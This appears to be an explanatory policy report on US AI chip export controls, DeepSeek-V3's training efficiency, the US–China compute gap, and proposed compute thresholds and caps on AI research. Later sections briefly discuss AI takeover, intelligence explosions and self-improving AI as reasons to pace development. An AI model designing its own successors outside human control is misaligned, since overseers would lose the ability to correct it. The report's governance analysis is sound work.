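The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first export rule on October 7, 2022. It required a license to export chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and communication with other chips, as Nvidia's A100 and H100 did. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China that did AI arithmetic at the same speed but had slower links to other chips. In October 2023, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to chips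 like the H800.

| Date | Change | Nvidia chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on speed combined with chip-to-chip links | A100, H100 |
| October 2023 | Limits on processing performance, whatever the links | A800, H800 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | None directly |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of a weaker chip made for China, reversed after three months | H20 |
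| January 2026 | Case-by-case review instead of presumed denial | H200 and weaker chips |
| November 2026 | License for chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | All advanced AI chips |

The 2024 controls, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, mainly targeted China's ability to make its own chips. Under President Trump, the US reversed its ban on selling H20 chips to China, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but it never took effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

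The current terms for direct sales come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule scores chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed can get a license. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000, so the bureau presumes that it will refuse license applications for it.

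The exporter must also show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.

In July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that there had so far been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy domestic chips, was also limiting imports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each approved company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips under its American license but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

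Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that Washington had approved ten buyers, that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. At about $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys only 80,000, so most of the 600,000 cannot have been part of that quarter's sales. In early December 2026, American law allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China with a license, but the company was not shipping any.

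### Where DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, started the argument about whether the controls work. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.788 million H800 GPU hours for the final training run, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Meta had used 30.84 million H100 GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, yet DeepSeek's model did better on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

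The usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens shows where the 11-fold difference came from:

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Training Llama took 11.5 times as many operations and 11.1 times as many chip-hours as training DeepSeek's model. Each chip therefore did useful work at about the same rate in both runs, roughly 330 to 340 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek used fewer chip-hours almost entirely because its model needed fewer operations to train.

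The saving in computation comes from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design. The model has 671 billion parameters, but most of its layers send each token to only 8 of 256 specialized subnetworks, plus one that all tokens share. It therefore uses only 37 billion parameters per token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. This explains the low training compute but doesn't fully explain how the model performed so well with so little of it. In a direct comparison, Tian and colleagues measured a roughly sevenfold gain from this kind of design, so better data and training methods probably contributed too.

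DeepSeek trained at low precision, storing many of the numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. This doubles the chip's rated speed and halves the data it has to move, but rounding errors can build up. To limit them, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks and added up results at higher precision. In its tests, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of ordinary 16-bit training.

Low precision doubled the rated speed of DeepSeek's chips, but they did no more useful work per hour than Meta's. This is probably because a mixture-of-experts model constantly sends tokens from one chip to another, and the H800's links are slow. DeepSeek wrote its own communication software and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for it. The speed gained from low precision seems to have roughly made up for this communication overhead.

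Multi-head latent attention, the third well-known technique, mostly saves memory when people use the model, so one chip can serve many more users at once. To produce the next token, a Transformer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. With ordinary attention, a model of DeepSeek-V3's shape would store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version with 576 numbers, 57 times fewer. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the compressed version takes up about 7 GB, compared with 52 GB for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses a simpler memory-saving method.

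Llama was also easy to beat because Meta had chosen a plain dense design, which was more stable to train. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, five months of progress would explain only a factor of 1.6. Most of the 11-fold gap would then come from differences between the two developers' methods.

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) instead compared DeepSeek-V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train 9 to 12 months earlier. If costs fall fourfold a year, an equally good model should by then have been three to four times cheaper. Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3 to be weaker by about a factor of 2 in compute, so a model eight times cheaper would have been "on trend". If Sonnet cost $30 million, DeepSeek-V3 was only about five times cheaper. Anthropic has not published the exact cost, so outsiders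 cannot check this, but the argument does not depend on a precise number.

### What the final run leaves out

DeepSeek's report gives a figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training run, equivalent to about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. This excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. DeepSeek reportedly owned around 50,000 chips of the same generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, which Amodei values at about $1 billion. Together, those chips could have supplied the same number of chip-hours in about 56 hours.

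The final run was a small part of what the company did with its fleet, whatever the fleet's exact size. The company also used chips to test ideas, prepare data, serve users and train models that failed or were not ready. The estimate of OpenAI's research compute cited earlier suggests a similar pattern.

Now that DeepSeek has published its methods, a competent team with 2,048 chips could probably repeat the DeepSeek-V3 training run, which makes it harder to keep models of that level out of reach. But we cannot infer from the $5.6 million training cost how few chips a company needs to invent the methods in the first place. A rule that left DeepSeek with only 2,048 chips might well have prevented or delayed the model.

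### The compute gap in late 2026

In January 2025 Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had a third to half as many chips as the major American AI companies, and expected the gap to grow with the next generation of data centers. The gap did grow, and Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

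The Chinese site is in Inner Mongolia and belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. The Huawei site's computers draw 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly two thirds more than actual H100s need. These estimates are based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. They may overstate the site's capacity because they count a chip's peak speed, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that operations per second alone are an incomplete measure.

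Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the world's largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site held the record with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, Huawei's site is 27 months behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei's site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same pace, the site will by then have fallen from 7% of the largest data center's capacity to under 3%.

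*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers in its data, and China had 15%. The paper counts machines by location, so a cluster in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company does not count toward China's share.

Huawei cannot close the gap soon, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte should grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips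 by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

### How far Chinese models lag

Chinese models lag by much less than 27 months. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months on its Capabilities Index. The calculation predates models released in 2026, so the gap may have changed. Benchmarks may also make the gap look smaller than it is in ordinary use. Amodei noted that DeepSeek-V3 came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some tests but remained much worse at real programming work.

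A lag of seven months may seem too short for developers with so little hardware, but simple arithmetic gives a similar result. Suppose that both sides have equally good software, that training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, and that efficiency improves g-fold. The leader's effective compute then grows 5 × g times a year. A follower with one fourteenth of the compute reaches the leader's present level after

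t = ln 14 ÷ ln(5 × g)

years. This is 12 months if g is 3 and 8 months if g is 10. The faster everything improves, the less time a given shortage of chips costs. The 14-fold gap describes the largest sites at the end of 2026, and in earlier years the difference was smaller, so an average lag of seven months is roughly what one would expect even if Chinese software were no better than American software.

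Chinese developers have also started to use domestic chips, with more progress in running models than in training them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written after Washington had again allowed H20 sales, reported that DeepSeek still generated most of its output on Western chips and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. That had partly changed by December 2026, when DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

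Software is a further obstacle to training models on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few more years whenever they can get them. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is accurate, the main remaining problem is how many chips China can make.

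### Smuggling, stockpiles, rented chips and distillation

For years Nvidia denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. The company later did not want Nvidia to inspect some of the chips in its data centers, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

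Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would have 70% more capacity than Huawei's Horinger site. Amodei argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion worth of trade but hardly $10 billion or $100 billion. That is plausible, and it means that smuggling matters a great deal for a single company like DeepSeek but much less for a country that wants millions of chips.

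Stockpiles explain much of DeepSeek's early success. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s for roughly seven months in 2023, until the October export rule, and DeepSeek trained V3 on them. The H800 is worse than the H100 mainly in having slower connections to other chips, so V3 is little evidence of what a developer can do without good chips.

Renting chips was a bigger gap. A Chinese company needed a license to buy advanced chips even for a subsidiary abroad, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates to November 2023. It did not need one to use someone else's chips over the internet. The rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as aligning remote access with the existing limits on shipments.

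Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires an exporter to get a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center, or a group of linked ones, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

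Twelve million units correspond to about 760 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about four months. The limit is therefore tight for a frontier developer in 2026, but it still allows enough computing power to train a model like V3, which alarmed Washington less than two years earlier. The rule is too new to have affected any Chinese model released so far.

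Distillation weakens the experiment in another way, because it gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of American chips without moving any hardware. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. That is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, but DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning used only about 1.5 million examples, so 100,000 good ones could make a difference. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and nobody has measured how much their models gained.

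All four channels make the controls look weaker than complete controls would be. They also make Chinese developers look more efficient than they are, because outsiders who underestimate a company's chips will overestimate its software.

### Does efficiency defeat the controls?

After DeepSeek's success, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed or even backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, would have had much less reason to write their communication software if they had been able to buy chips with faster links.

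The other techniques fit this account less well. A company with plenty of chips also wants to serve more users from each one, and Western developers were already building mixture-of-experts models. The study by Mertens and colleagues also counts against the idea that scarcity made developers much more efficient. In that study, Microsoft, which had no shortage of chips, used compute far more efficiently than DeepSeek.

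Amodei answered the first reading by arguing that efficiency gains don't reduce demand for chips. A company that can train the same model for half the money will spend as much as before, or more, on a better one. American companies could apply DeepSeek's published methods to far more hardware. This is the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, and it keeps the better-equipped side ahead. Amodei also denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, because the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals.

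Amodei runs one of those rivals and has an obvious interest in the policy, but much of what has happened since supports this view. The hardware gap grew as predicted, and Chinese developers describe chips as a limit. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it had used less training compute. A month later Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, according to Bloomberg. Lin said that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to research. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) found the same caution elsewhere in the industry.

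Amodei was less accurate in predicting how the hardware gap would affect the models. He wrote that several companies could produce good reasoning models only until the leaders scaled up, and that China might be left without the most powerful systems in 2026 and 2027. By January 2026, Chinese developers showed no sign of dropping out of the race. The formula above suggests why, since a 14-fold shortage delays a follower by about a year. Even a 100-fold shortage would delay it by only 14 to 20 months, as long as it had equally good software and the frontier kept advancing at the same pace.

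The second reading describes the competition better, but its supporters often overstate what the controls can achieve. Controls that keep China at a small fraction of American compute can preserve a lead of several months to a year and a half. They cannot delay China's access to any particular ability for much longer than that, because the access effect lets followers reach it with fewer chips every year. Whether such a lead justifies the controls depends on what the United States does with it.

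The controls probably have a larger effect on how many people and AI agents a model can serve. A lagging developer can copy a training method in months, but with a fourteenth of the chips and the same software, it can run only a fourteenth as many copies of an equally demanding model. The volume of H200 sales therefore matters more than the fate of any single model. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if China bought three million H200s in 2026, its own chipmakers could not match that amount of computing power before 2028 or 2029. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong are a fifth of that number and have more than seven times the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

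## Rules that allow for algorithmic progress

Better algorithms gradually weaken compute thresholds and chip controls. In 2026, companies, researchers and California officials proposed rules that might last longer, ranging from a lower compute threshold to limits on AI research.

### A lower threshold for large companies

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal rules on catastrophic risks. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP offsets about two years of algorithmic progress if the yearly gain is threefold (the central case), or one year if it is tenfold (the high case).

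According to EconoTimes, David Sacks objected on November 30 that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute leading models take and that such a rule would burden small firms and independent developers. He has a point if compute is the only condition, because a well-funded startup can afford a run of that size. At 40% of rated speed, it takes about 7 million H100-hours, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. But the June framework also has two size conditions, and a startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget meets neither, so the framework would not cover it, whatever it trained. The objection applies better to the EU's AI Act, whose 10^25 FLOP threshold covers companies of any size.

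Sacks was responding to a newer appeal for legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, and the proposal may have changed since June. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only by persuading a federal court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. Sacks's objection would be justified if the draft lacks the size conditions, but it is unclear whether it keeps them.

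### A threshold that falls every year

Anthropic's framework adjusts the $500 million for inflation but not the 10^25 FLOP for algorithmic progress. A legislature could index both. If the threshold starts at T₀ and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the threshold after t years is

T = T₀ ÷ g^t

Starting from 10^25 FLOP in 2026, it would fall as follows:

| Year | Low case (g = 1.5) | Central case (g = 3) | High case (g = 10) |
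|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2027 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2028 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 2029 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 2030 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^21 |
| Cost of such a run in 2030 | $560,000 | $35,000 | $280 |

(The costs assume that chips keep gaining 49% in performance per dollar each year.)

By 2030 the low and high cases differ by a factor of 2,000, so a legislature that wrote the wrong rate into law would soon have a useless threshold. In the central case, the law would apply to training runs that a university department could pay for. Many of the resulting models would also be less capable than the formula implies, because small training runs have gained less from better algorithms than large ones. A threshold indexed to progress at the frontier therefore falls too fast once it reaches small runs.

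### Letting regulators move the threshold

An agency can adjust a threshold as new evidence arrives instead of committing to a rate of change in advance. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, vetoed in 2024, would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation and let a state agency set new compute thresholds. SB 53, which replaced it, requires only a yearly reassessment, and any change needs a new law.

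The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by adopting a delegated act under Article 51(3). The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period.

California stopped accepting comments for its first review in June 2026. If the legislature acts on the review's recommendations in 2027, the change will normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after comments closed. At the estimated rates, compute requirements fall almost sixfold in that time in the central case and 38-fold in the high case.

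A regulator can allow for the delay by initially setting the threshold lower than necessary. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the next change to the threshold is 19 months away, the threshold should be about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the central case and 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the high case. This causes more false alarms in the first year.

Regulators also need to know whether to track a fixed danger or the leading models. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so its standard rises as the frontier advances, which keeps the number of covered models small. However, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer because better models exist. Because of the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, a compute threshold aimed at that danger would have to fall over time, whereas one meant to cover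 only the leading models would have to rise with the compute used to train them, which has recently grown about fivefold a year.

### Defining coverage by capability

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the Center for Data Innovation calls on Congress to drop the fixed number. The think tank proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update the definition regularly. This definition would cover a dangerous model whether its abilities came from more chips, better algorithms, distillation or longer reasoning. New York moved the other way in March 2026, when it removed the RAISE Act's clause on distilled models and adopted California's wording.

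The main difficulty is that developers may not know before training whether the law will apply to them, because there is no model to test yet. They can extrapolate from smaller models, but not very precisely. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds 7 to 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a developer extrapolating from a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would expect a gain of 14 to 32 points. A developer that knows its own methods can narrow that range, but a general index does not show when a particular dangerous skill will appear.

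Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but these versions have not been through post-training and may perform far below the final model. If the law applies only once a finished model passes a test, duties such as protecting the parameters from theft start too late.

Enforcement depends on who tests the models, and Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Its leaked draft would let AI companies pay their evaluators and would not require evaluators to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the easiest tests at the lowest price. The danger is greater if the test determines whether the law applies, because a lenient evaluator could then exempt a model from every other requirement.

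Rules could also use a low compute threshold as a first filter, then test the capabilities of models above it. Anthropic's framework works partly this way. Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They would also report at least every six months on all their models, including much riskier ones that they use only internally. The best models have recently gained about 15 index points a year, or 7 to 8 points between reports six months apart.

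### Regulating the company

Revenue and research spending are easier to audit than training compute, and better algorithms don't move a large company below a spending threshold. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research would remain covered if its next model took 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26. A spending threshold alone would fix the problem that Anthropic's December disclosure revealed, but Anthropic's own framework would fix it only partly, because a developer must also exceed the compute threshold to be covered.

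A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, $500 million in annual research spending, 500 employees working on AI, and training compute above 10^26 FLOP. A commission could adjust the compute figure.

A rule based on company size would cover the first developers to reach a dangerous ability but not the many small ones that could reach it later. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.49-fold per dollar, the cost of a given result falls about 4.5-fold a year, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.1 million in three years. The rule would still give time to prepare before small developers reach that ability, for example by improving defenses against biological and cyber attacks. Such defenses make up the second half of Anthropic's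 framework.

On November 18, the Governor of California went to the other extreme on scope, recommending baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

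Algorithmic progress cannot make standards outdated if they apply to literally all AI companies, because there is no threshold to fall below. But such standards would also cover a four-person company that adapts a small open model for dentists, so Sacks's objection about compliance costs is much stronger here than against Anthropic's framework. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by making the testing requirements depend on risk, but they would still have to solve the measurement problem.

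### Verified accounts of compute use

Some researchers want to slow algorithmic progress instead of adapting rules to it. They call this "pacing", which Lifland (2026) defines in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to do this.

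Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argues that delaying large training runs is not enough. If researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, they build up a "software overhang" that the next training run can use all at once. At threefold yearly progress, a two-year delay would produce a ninefold gain, equivalent to about 9 index points or seven months of recent frontier progress. Someone could also steal the unused methods.

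The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to account for all their compute, including research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how verified compute allocation disclosures would work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as the chip type, the hours used, the model and the data.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Work counts as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also improves safety.
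3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In one example, a company uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% purely to serve customers. After a reallocation, these shares would be 20% and 51%. The company would keep all its chips and could earn more from them in the short term.

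### What a 15% cap would do

In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI) by about a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over, so governments would need to use that time to arrange something more durable.

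A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Lowering the research share of compute from 66% to 15% cuts research compute 4.4-fold. But because the cap limits a share, the permitted amount grows with the company's total compute. If that total doubles every seven months, as the capacity of the world's largest data center has, research compute returns to its old level after about 15 months. It then keeps growing as fast as before, about 15 months behind where it would have been, unless regulators keep lowering the cap.

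The effect on algorithms depends on how much research relies on compute. One model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses makes software progress proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same researchers and 4.4 times less compute, progress would initially run at about half speed. In the central case, a threshold would then take four years instead of two to lose a factor of ten. If AI agents do the research on the same capped chips, labor also falls 4.4-fold, and progress slows by the same factor. The exponents are guesses, and the evidence on how well researchers can replace chips is poor.

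Tadepalli offers some indirect evidence that compute matters. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli calculates that the share drops below 50% after accounting for the extra chips the company would have wanted for its more productive researchers. Another model, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. However, that model assumes that software cannot keep accelerating on fixed hardware, and such acceleration is what the cap is supposed to delay.

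Capping the share of computing capacity that a company can use for research may not slow algorithmic progress much, since eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the past innovations in Barnett's catalog. Under a 15% cap, a company with as much computing capacity as SpaceX's Colossus 2 could still use the equivalent of 180,000 H100s for research, which would have been enough for every innovation in the catalog. The cap would work only by reducing the number and size of experiments the company could run.

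### Loopholes and other ways to set the limit

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure but also fairly easy to game. Dean and Larsen worry most that a company could exploit two loopholes without lying outright, by using outside compute for its research or by classifying capabilities research as something else. Some customers also have contracts that forbid the company from keeping their text, which leaves auditors with no transcripts to check.

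Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could defeat their basic method, but they think stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reports using 15%, the most the cap allows, might be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap. Finding undeclared chips is a separate task. The think tank IFP recommends that government and industry develop verification technology together and build a fully verifiable data center.

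An earlier proposal avoids some of the classification. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, which would discourage them from using it to gain an advantage, so auditors would not have to judge whether it was genuine. The two minimums leave at most 5% for everything else, a much tighter limit than 15%.

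Another option is to limit which models may do AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the TasteVal experiments, leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments doubled about every three months. If that trend held, models nine months behind would be about one-eighth as efficient at such tasks. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect in the long run.

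Leicht also discusses a speed limit on progress itself. Regulators would measure the result they care about, so developers could not use better algorithms or hidden chips to get around the limit as long as the tests were reliable. But restricting hardware would not be enough to enforce a strict limit. A developer with a large but fixed stock of chips should still gain 4 to 9 index points a year, so a limit of 3 points would also require slower research.

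If only the United States paces AI development, China might overtake it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US could pace and still stay ahead because it has about nine times as much AI compute. If Chinese companies used 66% of their compute for capabilities research and American companies used 15%, the American side would still have twice as much research compute. If American companies used only 5%, they would have less than China. The result also depends on the size of the US advantage. With a fivefold advantage, as in the 2025 count of AI supercomputers by location, the two sides would be about equal under a 15% cap. China could also pool its chips in one project while American companies divide theirs among competitors.

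Analysts also disagree about whether the compute should come from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves compute from customers to safety research early on. In the model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. Larsen and Dean would do nearly the opposite and give customers most of the freed compute. Gan's result depends on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, gives a reason to be wary of the companies' motives, which is that a slower frontier would be strategically useful to the leading labs even if their concern is sincere.

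California may be the first to try a cap. On December 7, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes as setting "speed limits". The bill would cap the share of compute that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Independent reviewers would verify monthly safety reports, and the state's emergency office would adjust the caps every quarter. Compute requirements fall by a factor of only 1.3 in three months in the central case and 1.8 in the high case, so quarterly adjustments could keep up. However, the caps would not cover a smaller developer outside the five that has caught up through better algorithms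 or distillation.

### Limits on research and publication

The most direct response to algorithmic progress is to restrict the research behind it. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the legislative package introduced in California on December 7 includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The moratorium's effect would depend largely on how it defines self-improving AI. Under the definition in the governor's recommendations, a company could avoid the moratorium by having an employee approve each design. A broader definition would cover ordinary programming with AI assistance, which is now part of most AI research.

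Even a moratorium that worked perfectly would prevent only the extra acceleration from self-improvement. Human-led research would go on weakening compute thresholds.

A ban that also covered human-led research would be much harder to enforce. A single modern chip is enough for experiments like those behind the original Transformer, so inspectors could not find such work by looking for large clusters. They would have to monitor what researchers do on ordinary equipment, including at universities. The same research makes AI cheaper to run and reduces its electricity use, so a ban would give up large benefits even where the work posed no danger.

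A ban on publication would be less drastic. It would slow the access effect, because followers would have to rediscover or steal each method. But leading companies already keep many methods secret, and a ban would help them stay ahead of smaller competitors and universities. An American ban would not stop Chinese developers from publishing their methods, as DeepSeek did for V3. In its framework, Anthropic asks for regular security tests that cover companies' algorithmic secrets, which would be milder than a ban.

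Secrecy would also make the other rules harder to design. Nearly everything outsiders know about the rate of algorithmic progress comes from published methods, open models and voluntary disclosures. Without these sources, a regulator setting next year's threshold would have to get that information directly from the companies, which would need to be legally required to report it.
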